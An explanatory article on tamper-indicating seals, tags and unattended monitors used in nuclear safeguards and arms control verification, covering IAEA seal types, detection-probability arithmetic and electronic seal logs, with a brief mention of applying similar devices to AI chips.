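# Seals, tags and unattended monitoring equipment in treaty verification

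## What seals, tags and unattended monitors are for

Inspectors leave seals, tags and unattended monitors in a facility so they can later establish what happened there while they were away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses them at civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. American laboratories developed tags for counting missiles under arms control treaties. Some recent proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence would put similar devices on computer chips and in data centers.

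Inspectors need seals, tags and unattended monitors because they are not on site between visits. The inspecting party (the state or agency that checks compliance) can count and measure what it finds during a visit, but then it leaves, often for months, while the host (the party whose facility or items are under inspection) stays. Unless the inspectors can show that nobody touched the items in between, they have to measure everything again at the next visit. They use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record showing that an earlier measurement or count still holds.

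Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, introduces the problem with a classroom exercise. The class puts an item into a box, and the instructor takes the box home overnight. The students must work out how they could know the next morning that nobody had removed, replaced or altered the item.

### The host as adversary

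Johnston and Maerli (2003) explained in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* why methods from ordinary security are poorly suited to treaty verification. A company that guards a warehouse owns the building and the goods, employs the guards, and worries about thieves and dishonest employees. An inspecting party installs its equipment in a building owned by the suspect, the inspected country, which also owns the items being monitored. Unlike a warehouse employee who steals from the company, a technician who helps conceal a violation is probably obeying the government.

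The host also has the resources of a state, including specialists in electronics, encryption and surreptitious entry. Johnston and Maerli estimate that it has a million to a billion times the people and funds of an individual or small group. That figure is very rough, but the host clearly has more resources, and this is their main reason for not assuming that a seal good enough for a domestic storeroom is good enough for a treaty.

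The host may also have years to work on defeating a device. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, described tags that Sandia designed to resist copying even after years in the hands of a determined adversary. He thought that for some systems such an adversary might spend several million dollars to duplicate a single tag. The host can stop a device that runs on the building's power by switching off the supply, so Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, listed independence from the facility operator's power supply among the attributes of a good seal, along with the ability to work unattended for months or years.

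The inspecting party cannot rely on keeping the design of its equipment secret. A host has legitimate worries about safety and espionage, and Johnston and Maerli noted that it may insist on understanding and approving any monitoring hardware that comes into its facility. Designers assume the host is an adversary without accusing it of bad faith. In a treaty between two states, this assumption applies to both, because each hosts inspections and inspects the other.

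### Containment, surveillance and seals

The IAEA distinguishes containment from surveillance in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Containment is the physical structure, such as a wall, cask or cabinet, that prevents anyone from reaching or moving items undetected. Surveillance is the collection of information by inspectors or recording devices such as cameras. The agency uses both to supplement its accounting of nuclear material. If a seal or camera indicates something odd, the agency verifies the material itself before concluding whether any is missing.

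A seal closes the containment by joining its movable parts, such as a drum and its lid, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. Hymel's slides define a seal as a device that leaves lasting, unambiguous evidence of entry, and add that seals are not locks.

People often confuse seals with locks. A lock resists or delays entry, and a burglar alarm reports it at once. As Johnston and Garcia (2002) pointed out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a seal only records entry, and the record is useless until somebody inspects it. A lock would not help much against a host with months to work on it. The host may also have good reasons to open a container, such as an emergency. The inspecting party can accept this, provided it finds out.

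Seals are either passive or active. A passive seal has no electronics to monitor it. A typical one is a wire loop whose ends close inside a small body, which the inspector later removes or examines in place. An active seal has a battery and a circuit that continuously checks a loop, often of optical fiber, and logs each opening and closing. Passive seals are cheap, but Hymel noted that they give no timely warning, may need forensic examination, and require an inspector to come close, which exposes the inspector to radiation around nuclear material. Active seals can report an opening promptly and from a distance, but they cost more and need reading equipment and sometimes maintenance.

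Unattended monitoring applies the same idea to cameras, radiation detectors and other sensors that record for weeks or months with no inspector present. A host that could get inside a sensor undetected could change what it recorded, so the sensor needs a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that shows evidence of being opened or pierced.

### Why a seal must also be a tag

A tag is a device or feature that identifies one particular item and is hard to copy or move to another. A car's license plate is a familiar but rather weak tag.

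Tags were proposed to solve a counting problem. Suppose inspectors find thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at another in June and fifty at a third in December. They cannot tell whether the total ever exceeded the treaty limit, because the host may have moved missiles between visits. Fetter and Garwin used this example in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989) to argue for issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged weapons, and a single untagged missile found anywhere is evidence of a violation.

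Fetter and Garwin's scheme needs the right number of tags, a way to tie each tag to one weapon, and a protocol for checking that a tag is genuine. The host must not be able to copy a tag, make the tag reader register a tag that is not there, or swap a tag between weapons without the inspecting party's knowledge. A tag can be removable as long as it shows that somebody removed it. Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that no tag can stop the host from controlling access to the evidence. A cheating host would sooner delay or refuse an inspection than let inspectors approach an untagged missile, so the inspecting party would probably have to act on the refusal.

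A good tag has to work partly as a seal, because it must show whether it has been removed. A seal also needs an identity of its own, as a tag does. Without one, the host can cut the seal off, open the container and fit a new seal of the same make, and inspectors will never see any evidence the discarded seal may carry. Tolk counted the substitution of identical components among the easiest ways to defeat seals and secure containers.

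Here, "defeating" a device means gaining access to what it protects without leaving evidence that the inspection procedure detects. A host that smashes a seal has not defeated it, because the next inspector will find it broken. Defeating a tag means copying it or transferring it to another item without detection.

### What a working seal needs

A seal works only if it has a unique identity and opening it causes a change that is hard to repair. The inspecting party must also hold a trusted record of the seal's original state and follow a procedure for comparing the seal with that record.

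The simplest unique identifier is a serial number, but another factory can stamp the same one. Tolk passed on a rule from his Sandia colleague Don Bauder that anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design. Random features, such as reflective particles scattered through an adhesive, are of interest because even the maker could not easily reproduce them.

A seal's identity alone cannot show whether the host has opened the original seal and closed it again. Opening the seal must therefore cause a change that the host cannot undo or hide, even with a good workshop and several months.

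An inspector needs an earlier reading of a random pattern to compare with the current one. The host must not have access to this baseline record, because anyone who can alter it can make a counterfeit match. Johnston and Maerli raised a related worry about the IAEA's practice of storing verification hardware and calibration standards unattended inside the facilities it inspects, often under seals they considered too weak for the purpose.

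Johnston and Garcia held that a seal is only as good as the way people use it, from purchase, shipping and storage through installation and inspection to disposal and staff training. Before IAEA inspectors accept that a seal has done its job, they must examine the seal, the means of attaching it, and the enclosure. Someone could cut into the side of a drum and patch the hole, leaving the seal intact. Sandia National Laboratories described checking containers as complex and still given too little attention, partly because the facilities, not the IAEA, specify the containers for nuclear material.

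### Sampling: a worked example

Inspectors seldom have time to check every seal, so they check a random sample. Suppose that a store holds 1,000 sealed containers, that the host has covertly opened 10 of them, and that the inspector checks 200 at random. Each opened container has a chance of 200/1,000, or 0.2, of falling into the sample, and a chance of 0.8 of escaping it. The chance that all ten escape is about 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance of picking at least one is

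1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

The inspector catches the host with a probability of 89%, provided that he recognizes every defeat he examines. Now suppose that he recognizes a defeated seal only 30% of the time. Each opened container then has a chance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of being both picked and recognized, and the result falls to

1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 0.46.

If the host has opened D of N containers, and an inspector checks n of the N and has probability p of recognizing tampering when checking an opened one, the chance of detecting at least one opening is about 1 − (1 − pn/N)^D. The IAEA calls the chance of picking a defective item the selection probability and the chance of recognizing it the identification probability. Together they make up the detection probability.

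The formula treats the ten containers as independent draws, but an inspector never checks the same container twice. The exact calculation, which accounts for this, gives 89.4% in the first case, compared with 89.3% from the formula.

To plan inspections, the IAEA sets p to 1 in the same approximation and solves for the sample size: n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where β is the agency's accepted chance of missing the violation. Its "high" verification level, a 90% chance of detection, requires 206 checks at the store in the example. The chance of detection depends heavily on how many containers the host needs to open. If the host needs only one, checking 200 seals gives a 20% chance of detection even if the inspector recognizes every defeated seal, and 6% if the inspector recognizes only three in ten.

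Fetter and Garwin's case for tags uses similar arithmetic. They imagined 100 untagged missiles hidden in a deployment area. Each inspection would cover 1% of the area and have a 20% chance of finding any missile there. Four inspections a year would give an 80% chance of discovery within two years, however many missiles the treaty allowed.

An inspector can make up for poor recognition by checking more containers. With p at 30%, the inspector would have to check 667 containers to restore the 89% probability of detection. But this works only if the inspector has an independent chance of recognizing each defeat. If the host instead uses one method throughout, and there is a 30% chance that the inspection procedure can reveal that method at all, the probability of detection is 0.3 × 0.89, or about 27%, and no amount of checking can raise it above 30%.

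The 30% is only an illustration, but the assumption of perfect recognition needs defending. The IAEA treats checking a seal as a yes-or-no test and notes that calculations often assume, for simplicity, that such tests are free of error, although some allow for mistakes. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, judged that most seals of the time were highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, but accepted that better seals or better use could change this.

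A more suspicious inspector would recognize more defeated seals but also reject more intact ones. Johnston and Garcia regarded missing a defeated seal and rejecting an intact one as about equally undesirable in most applications. An inspector who wrongly rejects 1% of intact seals will raise two false alarms, on average, when checking 200 of them, and each is an implied accusation against the host. Fetter and Garwin feared that a background of frequent false alarms would make cheating easier, and that a host might even cause them on purpose.

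### Where the evidence comes from

No source of evidence gives the value of p directly. Service records show how many devices inspectors used, how long they lasted and how often they failed. Field cases show what happened when a host cut off or removed the equipment. A red team, a group that tries to defeat a device to find its weaknesses, can prove that an attack works under test conditions, but not that any host has used it. Laboratory tests measure how reliably a reader distinguishes one physical fingerprint from another. Treaty development programs and joint exercises are better evidence of what rivals would accept in their own facilities than of how well a device would resist a state's attempts to defeat it. The evidence on AI chips and data centers consists of a few recent cases and a number of design studies.

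A successful covert defeat of a seal, tag or unattended monitor leaves no record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest widely used verification systems for nonproliferation, arms limitation and test bans had no known major failures. That is real evidence about whole systems, which combine inspections with satellites and intelligence, but it supports only limited conclusions about a seal, which could have been defeated without anyone knowing. Johnston and Garcia observed that security is considered successful when nothing happens. By that measure, a perfectly defeated seal looks the same as a sound one. Those who test seals cannot be sure either, because they never know whether they have found the best attack. Another team or an adversary may find a better one, perhaps years later.

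## Passive seals in IAEA service

The seal IAEA inspectors have used most often is a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. The agency calls this design the E-CAP or CAPS seal and has used it since the 1960s.

### The life of a metal cap seal

A metal cap seal consists of a base and a cap that snaps onto it. Its identifying marks are on the inside. *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, a Sandia paper by White, Parada and colleagues (2024), describes them as an identification number and a random pattern of scratches, which staff add by hand. The IAEA records the marks before it issues the seal to an inspector, and therefore before the seal reaches the host. A forger could stamp the right number into a copy, but would also have to reproduce scratches that nobody can see while the seal is closed.

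At the facility, the inspector runs a multistranded wire around the item, threads it between the base and the cap, and snaps the seal shut (Wagman, *Small device, big effect*, IAEA bulletin, 2022). The seal can be used only once, so a host that pries off the cap should not be able to put it back without leaving traces.

At a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container. This has to happen on site because the staff in Vienna never see the container and would miss a patched hole in its side. The inspector then cuts the wire, takes the whole seal away and fits a new one. White and colleagues called regular replacement a best practice because a seal left in place longer gives an adversary more time to plan an attack and to exploit a container already opened.

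According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to its member states, a laboratory monitors returned seals for radiation. Staff at headquarters compare the marks inside each seal with the original record. If the marks differ, somebody has substituted a copy. Even when they match, the staff must still look for signs that somebody opened the original seal and closed it again.

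### Waiting for the result

An inspector removing a metal seal can see on site whether its wire has been severed, but the agency can detect a good copy of the seal only in Vienna. By then the container has a new seal, which cannot show whether anything was removed before it was attached. If the old seal was a copy, the agency has to send someone back to measure the contents.

The inspector also cannot use the seal result to guide the rest of the visit. If he had it on the spot, he could measure the contents of a suspect container, check more of the seals around it, and ask the operator for an explanation. The delay matters most for material such as separated plutonium, which the IAEA inspects more often because a state could turn it into a weapon sooner. Any wait for a seal result reduces the warning time that the extra visits provide.

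Checking the seals also takes a lot of work. White and colleagues described the time, effort and cost as significant, but didn't give a sum. In 2016 the IAEA said it distributed and verified about 16,000 metal cap seals a year, which is about 64 per working day, assuming 250 working days a year. Somebody had to mark and record each seal, carry it to a facility, bring it back and examine it.

### Adhesive seals

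For short jobs, such as keeping a cabinet shut until the next morning, inspectors can use an adhesive seal, a numbered label that they stick across the joint between a lid and its container. It is less trouble than a metal seal and doesn't need a place to thread a wire loop. The glue grips the surface more strongly than the layers of the label grip each other, so anybody who peels the label off tears it or leaves part of it behind. On some designs a printed warning also appears. The same idea is familiar from shops, and the slides *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, 2024) list stickers alongside the foils and shrink wraps on medicines and food.

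An adhesive seal's protection depends on the bond between the label and the surface. Dust, damp or rough paint can weaken the bond from the start, and heat, light and radiation can change the glue later. After some months, an inspector may be unable to tell whether an edge came loose by itself or somebody lifted it. The host can also study the label at leisure, because its identifying marks are on the outside. Adhesive seals are therefore best used for hours or days, for example during a break in an inspection or until the inspector can fit a wire seal.

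### What the service record can establish

Wagman reported that the IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021. An IAEA news item put the total for all kinds of seal that year at 27,900, so about three in five were passive. *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2022, gives the latest available figure, nearly 30,000 seals a year. Inspectors spent about 14,100 days in the field that year, or roughly one day for every two seals. The number of seals in place at any one time may be higher than these counts of seals verified, because a seal that stays on a cask for several years between checks does not appear in every annual count.

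A photograph from August 1967 in Wagman's article shows an inspector applying an IAEA seal to a valve at a plant in West Valley, New York, during the agency's first inspection of spent reactor fuel processing. The metal seal has stayed in use on this scale since that decade, which is good evidence that it is sturdy enough for nuclear facilities and simple enough for inspectors to apply correctly most of the time. But White and colleagues pointed out that the longer a seal design remains in use, the longer an adversary who has found a weakness in it can benefit.

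The counts are less useful for estimating honest mistakes, because none includes the number of seals that were damaged, misrecorded or tampered with. Until recently, inspectors manually managed the records of who had attached each seal, where and when. A wrong entry or accidental damage can make a genuine seal look suspicious. If, for illustration, only one metal seal in a thousand came back with damage or paperwork that nobody could explain, the agency would have 16 cases to resolve each year. The IAEA does publish a reliability figure of over 99.9% for its equipment in the field, but this covers cameras, sensors and electronic seals, which can break down in ways that a metal cap cannot.

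Even a perfect record would reveal little about covert defeats. Suppose that the staff in Vienna examine 16,000 seals in a year and find no tampering. If they recognize 30% of defeated seals, and have an independent chance with each, then nine defeated seals would all get past them with a probability of

0.7^9 ≈ 0.04.

A year in which the staff found no defeated seals would then be hard to reconcile with nine or more defeats. But if the staff recognize only 1% of defeated seals, even 300 would have a 5% chance of all getting through, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The 16,000 seals examined do not enter the calculation, and examining thousands of intact seals does not measure how well the staff recognize defeated ones. Measuring that requires someone to defeat seals on purpose and see whether the examiners notice.

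In 2016, the IAEA reported that it deployed about 2,000 fiber-optic seals a year, typically together with metal cap seals, to improve reliability.

### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

In 2022 the IAEA began to replace the metal cap seal with the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), which inspectors can check without removing it. Agency staff took 12 months to go from a concept to an authorized seal, testing thousands of variations.

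The new seal is about the size of the old one, and its body is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, a tough transparent plastic. An inspector can close it without tools, and it has no battery and needs no maintenance while in place. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces, and the IAEA says nobody can replicate them without detection. Wagman's description does not specify whether the patterns are random or follow a design. According to the rule Tolk passed on, others could copy a design.

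The inspector checks the seal with a reader that has a special lens, a light and dedicated software. When attaching a seal, the inspector enters its location and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters with the other information. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new photographs with the originals. The reader automatically records who attached and checked the seal, where and when, which removes one source of clerical error. Nicolette Seyffert, an information security officer on the IAEA's project team, told Wagman that with the reader it is "immediately obvious if a seal was tampered with".

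That would remove the wait for a result, but it would also require the agency to trust a portable reader. The IAEA records the metal seal's baseline before the seal leaves headquarters and later compares the seal with that record there, whereas an inspector takes the new seal's reference photographs and compares them inside the host's facility. Sending the photographs to headquarters guards against later changes to the record, but the agency must also make sure that nobody has interfered with the reader. Neither Wagman nor the annual report gave figures for how often the reader misses a tampered seal or rejects an intact one, so the claim that tampering is immediately obvious rests on the agency's own assessment.

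Leaving seals in place also has drawbacks. A laboratory can take a seal apart and examine every surface, whereas a reader relies on photographs of the closed seal. Inspectors who don't need to cut a seal off may also leave it on a container for years, losing the protection that White and colleagues saw in regular replacement. The IAEA could address both problems by continuing to remove some of the new seals and examine them in Vienna. It says the new seal reduces the need for returns, which leaves room for some to continue.

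Replacement has been slow. The IAEA said it produced and deployed only "several" of the new seals in 2022 and planned to expand their use in 2023, eventually replacing all the traditional seals, especially those in hard-to-reach places. In July 2024 it reported that the new seal "is starting to replace" the metal one, and in its report for the period to June 2025 it wrote that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" it. The agency gave no count or share either time. Both seals were therefore in service in mid-2025, and full replacement was still some way off.

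IAEA staff had expected replacing the metal seal to be difficult. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that the metal seal had become ingrained in the culture of safeguards. Its successor had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and be acceptable for joint use, in which the IAEA shares equipment with national or regional authorities.

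### Sandia's color-changing seal

The metal seal and the FVPS both depend on comparison with an earlier record. White and colleagues at Sandia worked on a seal that would make tampering visible to anyone who looked at it. They designed it during the same period as the FVPS and used the IAEA's published requirements as a guide, but the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International noted that the IAEA was not a customer.

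The seal, called the Puck, is a transparent plastic disc 30 mm across and 15 mm high. It contains chopped-up water beads of several colors that have absorbed a solution of L-DOPA, a colorless chemical that turns dark brown when it reacts with oxygen. The beads keep their colors as long as the shell is airtight. If somebody drills into it, air enters and the whole interior permanently turns black. The arrangement of colored pieces differs from one Puck to the next, so it can also serve as a unique identifier.

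The wire was the hardest part of the design, because the inspector has to push it through an airtight shell without letting in any air. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early plan to insert the wire through a pocket of glue and harden the glue with an ultraviolet penlight. The team decided that glue alone would not hold the wire against the 30 kg load the IAEA specified. The later prototype grips the wire with small teeth, like a cable tie. Soft plugs, which the wire pierces on its way in and out, are meant to keep the shell airtight in normal use, but a hard pull collapses a cone inside the shell and lets in air.

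White and colleagues built 83 Pucks for testing. One turned black by itself after leaving the oxygen-free box in which the team had assembled it, and four more did so after the team inserted the wire, a failure rate of 6% before the seals entered service. An inspector could throw away a seal that failed during installation, but might already have left if it darkened an hour or two later. The prototypes also turned black, as intended, when the team pulled out the wire.

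The IAEA had asked for a seal body that would survive a fall of 1.2 m and a person stepping on it. The Pucks showed no damage after drops of up to 3 m or under loads of up to 350 pounds (about 160 kg). Heat was more of a problem. The IAEA wanted a seal to last up to three years at temperatures between −50 and 150 °C. The team tested the Pucks only from −30 to 70 °C, for no more than four days, and those at 55 and 70 °C darkened noticeably. Ultraviolet light had a similar effect.

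The team also left eight Pucks for 12 days in a chamber with a neutron source. Those about 15 to 20 cm away, where the dose rate was thousands of times the natural background, looked much like an unirradiated Puck, and those the team then drilled turned black within half an hour. The Pucks touching the source went almost completely black without any tampering, and the team saw no further change when they drilled into Pucks stored directly under the source. A seal in that condition would give a false alarm and could no longer reveal real tampering.

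The Pucks also darkened at room temperature over two to four months. To find the cause, White and colleagues made 85 of them in 17 variations. Every Puck with plugs aged significantly, and some became dark enough within three to four months for an inspector to suspect tampering. Only those without plugs still looked fresh after four months, but the seal cannot take a wire without them. White's slides described a slightly smaller study of 70 Pucks, in which five had given false alarms after three days and about 20 after 128 days, far too many for a seal that may have to stay in place for years.

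White and colleagues suspected that the plug material dries out, becomes porous and lets in small amounts of air, and they began looking for a different rubber. Aged Pucks that had darkened only partly still turned fully black within an hour or two of drilling. But these experiments tested whether the Pucks respond to air, and the experimenters did not try to hide the hole. The results do not show how well a Puck would reveal tampering by someone who understood how it worked and had months to prepare.

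## Fiber-optic and electronic seals that can be read on site

Inspectors could check some seals on site decades before the IAEA introduced the FVPS. *Containment and Surveillance Devices* (Campbell, Johnson and Stieff, 1978) described two high-security seals that an inspector could verify without removing them. Several seals the IAEA has used since then have a loop of optical fiber instead of metal wire. Light that enters one end of the loop comes out the other as long as the loop is intact.

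### The COBRA seal

The COBRA is the fiber-optic seal that the IAEA usually pairs with a metal cap seal. Its loop is a jacketed cable of many thin plastic fibers. The inspector cuts a piece to length, runs it around the item so that nobody can open the item without disturbing the cable, and puts both ends into a hinged seal body. As the inspector closes the body, a serrated blade inside it severs some of the fibers at random. The inspector then puts the seal in a reader, which shines light into the loop and photographs the ends of the fibers. Uncut fibers carry the light around and show up as bright dots, and severed ones stay dark. At the next visit, the inspector takes another photograph and compares it with the first. Harvey described a Sandia design that works this way in *An In Situ Verifiable Security Seal System for International Safeguards*.

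The pattern identifies the seal and shows whether the loop is intact. Anyone who cuts the loop and fits a new COBRA gets a different pattern, because the new blade severs different fibers. If a cable had 50 fibers and the blade severed 20 of them, for example, there would be about 47 trillion possible combinations. The real number of usable patterns is smaller, because a blade tends to cut neighboring fibers together and some differences don't show up in a photograph.

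A COBRA seal has no pattern until the inspector closes it, so the host cannot prepare a copy in advance. But as with the FVPS, the seal's reliability depends on a first photograph that the inspector takes inside the host's facility.

A later version, the COBRA V, has reflective metal flakes scattered through its transparent body, which appear in the same photograph as the fiber ends. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, explained that piercing the body would permanently disturb the arrangement of the flakes. This protects against someone who leaves the loop alone and tampers with the seal through its plastic body.

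Hymel noted that a COBRA costs more than a wire seal and takes longer to attach. It works well in most conditions, but it is sensitive to radiation. Radiation can darken the fibers so that they carry less light, which could change the pattern even if nobody has opened the container.

Pairing seals follows a more general rule. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, inspectors often use two devices where nuclear material is difficult to reach, choosing devices that don't share a way of failing or a weakness to tampering. Suppose an inspection has a 30% chance of detecting that a seal has been defeated, and the chance is the same for each of two seals. If the two chances are independent, the host gets past both seals with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of detection rises to 51%. If the same trick works on both seals and the inspection either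 detects it on both or misses it on both, the chance stays at 30%.

### From VACOSS to EOSS

A COBRA can show that somebody opened a container, but not when or how many times. Engineers at the Jülich nuclear research center in West Germany developed an electronic seal that records both. *The Application of Electronic Sealing Systems for Nuclear Material Monitoring* (Stein and Kennepohl, 1978) described a small, portable, reusable seal for rooms, containers and instruments, and named it VACOSS, for Variable Coding Seal System. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988) presented a version in which a battery-powered microprocessor monitored the fiber loop. An inspector could read the seal's records through an adapter box without removing the seal.

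Sandia National Laboratories listed the memory capacity of VACOSS as ten events and its battery life as 18 months. A seal on a door that staff use every day would fill that memory within days. In 1998, the IAEA required electronic seals to have room for 1,000 events, each with a time and a unique serial number. The seal had to record interference with its loop or case, its own state of health, and whatever inspectors did to it. Its battery had to last more than two years with one reading a day.

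The IAEA replaced VACOSS with the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), partly because the manufacturer no longer supported the older seal. The EOSS sends a laser pulse through its loop about every 125 milliseconds. If the pulses stop arriving, the seal records the date and time, and when they resume it records how long the loop was open. The light follows a path only 9 micrometers wide, which makes the fiber hard to rejoin accurately. In 2011 the IAEA said that nobody knew of a way to splice the fiber between two pulses. That statement covers only one method of attack and is not a test of the whole seal.

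The seal's loop can be more than 1,000 meters long. Up to 32 seals can share a connection, so an inspector can read them all from one place. The seal can also work with surveillance cameras. Facility staff may attach it if an inspector checks it before anyone removes it.

Prying open a metal cap leaves marks on it, but the fiber loop of an electronic seal can be unplugged and plugged back in, and it will carry light just as before. The only lasting evidence is in the seal's log. Smartt and Gastelum made the same point about sensors in general, writing that where an intruder can restore the original state, the record must be authenticated and impossible to reset.

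The EOSS therefore has to protect its log from a host who has the seal in his building for years. The electronics sit in an inner compartment with switches that detect opening, and a foil with fine wires lines the housing to detect drilling. The seal uses secret keys to check commands from the reader and to encrypt and authenticate the data it sends back. If it detects an attack on the housing, it deletes the keys, so an intruder who gets the circuit board cannot use it to produce messages that the inspector's reader will accept. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, can power the deletion even if the main batteries are dead. The main batteries are in an outer compartment, where IAEA staff can change them without disturbing the protected part.

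### Reading a log

The following log comes from an imaginary electronic seal on a storeroom door. The seal runs on the building's electricity, and its batteries have run down. Before the inspector arrives, the operator declares one entry, on April 8 between 09:00 and 11:00, to change a ventilation filter.

| No. | Date and time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | March 3, 10:12 | Inspector closes the loop |
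| 42 | April 8, 09:06 | Loop opens |
| 43 | April 8, 10:41 | Loop closes |
| 44 | April 19, 02:17 | Loop opens |
| 45 | April 19, 02:31 | Loop closes |
| 46 | May 6, 14:03 | Power fails |
| 47 | May 9, 08:20 | Power returns, loop closed |
| 48 | June 2, 09:30 | Inspector reads the seal |

The inspector first checks that the reader has authenticated the data, that the event numbers are consecutive, and that the seal's clock is correct. A missing number would suggest that somebody had deleted an event.

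The opening on April 8 lasted 95 minutes and fits the declaration. This confirms when the door was open, but not what the staff did inside. If they could have removed something from the room in that time, the inspector needs camera pictures or a new measurement to rule out a removal.

Nobody declared the April 19 opening, which lasted 14 minutes in the middle of the night. A clock error is unlikely, because the seal recorded the April 8 entry at the right time and its clock is still correct in June. The staff may have entered in an emergency and forgotten to report it, somebody may have unplugged the fiber by accident, or the entry may have been covert. The inspector asks the operator for an explanation, compares it with the facility's records and any camera pictures, and measures the contents if doubts remain. With a passive seal, the inspector would have known only that the loop had been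 open at some point since March.

The power failure lasted 66 hours and 17 minutes. The loop was closed before and after it, but the staff could have opened and closed the door during it. If the keys have survived, the seal has not detected an attack on its housing, but that is not evidence that the door stayed shut. A passive seal would have kept working without electricity, but one on the same door would not have survived the declared entry in April. For a door that staff need to use, a camera with its own power supply would be a better second device.

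### Seals that report by radio

An inspector who reads an EOSS every three months may learn of an opening three months late. The seal can also send its data by cable, but cabling hundreds of containers is expensive. Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) uses radio instead. Each container has a battery-powered seal with a fiber loop up to 50 meters long, a clock, sensors for tampering and temperature, and a processor that signs its messages. A nearby unit, which the designers called a translator, collects messages from all the seals and forwards them to a computer, which can send the data to inspectors elsewhere.

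The seals transmit when somebody opens a loop, and they also regularly send messages about their own condition. Without these regular messages, a host could open a container while blocking the radio signal, and the inspecting party would assume that nothing had happened. With them, the inspecting party can notice an interruption but cannot tell its cause, since a metal door or a faulty antenna can also interrupt the signal. Each seal stores its messages, however, so an inspector can later recover those that never arrived.

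Radio transmission uses power, and people would have to return to the containers to replace the batteries. Sandia National Laboratories put the battery life of an RMSA seal at four to five years, and Hymel's requirements set a minimum of five. Both are design figures, not results from seals that spent five years in a store. The RMSA's predecessor, the T-1, also sensed motion. The IAEA accepted the T-1 specifically for the KAMS store at the US government's Savannah River Site.

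### Under water and on welds

The IAEA uses ultrasonic sealing bolts to secure spent reactor fuel stored for years in deep pools, where an inspector cannot easily hold a camera to a seal or change its batteries. The bolt replaces an ordinary bolt on a container lid or holds together a stack of fuel bundles. It contains randomly arranged metal discs and a part that breaks if somebody tries to remove the bolt. An inspector lowers a probe that sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt, then compares the echoes from the discs with those recorded at installation.

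The discs identify the bolt, and the breakable part shows whether it has stayed in place. Inspectors can therefore tell a broken original from a substitute, which is useful in a dispute. Radiation does not affect the bolts, and the IAEA said they can last for decades, much longer than any battery-powered seal.

Some containers have welded lids, so the IAEA checks the weld itself. A laser scanner developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, maps the weld's surface in three dimensions, including pits, cracks and dents. Inspectors later rescan it and compare the maps. Anyone who cut and remade the weld would have to reproduce these irregularities to avoid detection. A related scanner recognizes individual cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that enrichment plants process, from the texture of their metal.

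Both scanners use features that the container already has, which helps when the host owns the container and will not let the inspecting party modify it. But a scan covers only the part of the surface that the laser reaches, so a map of the closure weld will not show a hole in the bottom.

### Passive and active seals compared

| | COBRA | EOSS | RMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Passive | Active | Active |
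| What it records | Whether somebody opened the loop | Each opening, with its time and duration | Openings and tampering, with their times |
| How inspectors read it | With a camera at the seal | With a reader, or remotely | By radio |
| Power | None | Batteries for two to three years, or an outside supply | Battery for four to five years or more |
| What an attacker may target | The fiber pattern, the body, the photographs, the reader | The loop, the housing, the keys, the clock, the log, the power supply, the reader | The same, and the radio link |

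Passive seals are cheaper to buy, but most of their cost comes after purchase. Nuclear Engineering International quoted an estimate that examining returned metal seals takes the IAEA about two staff. For the number of seals the IAEA checked in 2016, that is about 15 minutes per seal. A seal that inspectors can read on site saves this work, and one they can read remotely can also save journeys. Whether the savings cover the higher price depends on how often inspectors would otherwise have to visit.

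Passive and active seals also give false alarms for different reasons. On a passive seal, the usual causes are dirt, knocks and aging. These can affect an active seal too, but its electronics can also fail, and it checks the loop so often that even very rare errors add up. Eight pulses a second come to about 250 million a year. If one pulse in a billion went missing by chance and the seal treated each loss as an opening, each seal would log a false opening about once every four years, and 2,000 seals would log about 500 a year. A designer can avoid most of these by having the seal wait for two missed pulses in a row, but this gives an intruder twice as long to work on the fiber.

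An electronic seal's log makes false alarms easier to investigate. An inspector who finds a damaged passive seal has to consider anything that could have damaged it over a period of months. If an electronic seal recorded an opening lasting a fraction of a second while a crane was moving overhead, the operator can point to the crane as a possible cause, although the inspecting party still has to decide whether to believe that explanation.

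Hymel argued that active seals are more complex to attack because they are more sophisticated. An intruder has to deal with cryptography and a housing that responds to drilling, without causing an entry in the log. But active seals also have more parts to attack, and a flaw in the software or key handling could affect every seal of the same model at once, whereas an intruder who has forged one COBRA pattern still has to start again on the next seal.

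The IAEA has an independent body look for vulnerabilities in every sealing system it authorizes. That is a reason to trust these designs more than an untested product, but outsiders cannot tell how much more without the results. Active seals are clearly better at showing when they were opened, which helps the inspecting party whether or not they are harder to defeat.

### Seals in service and possible successors

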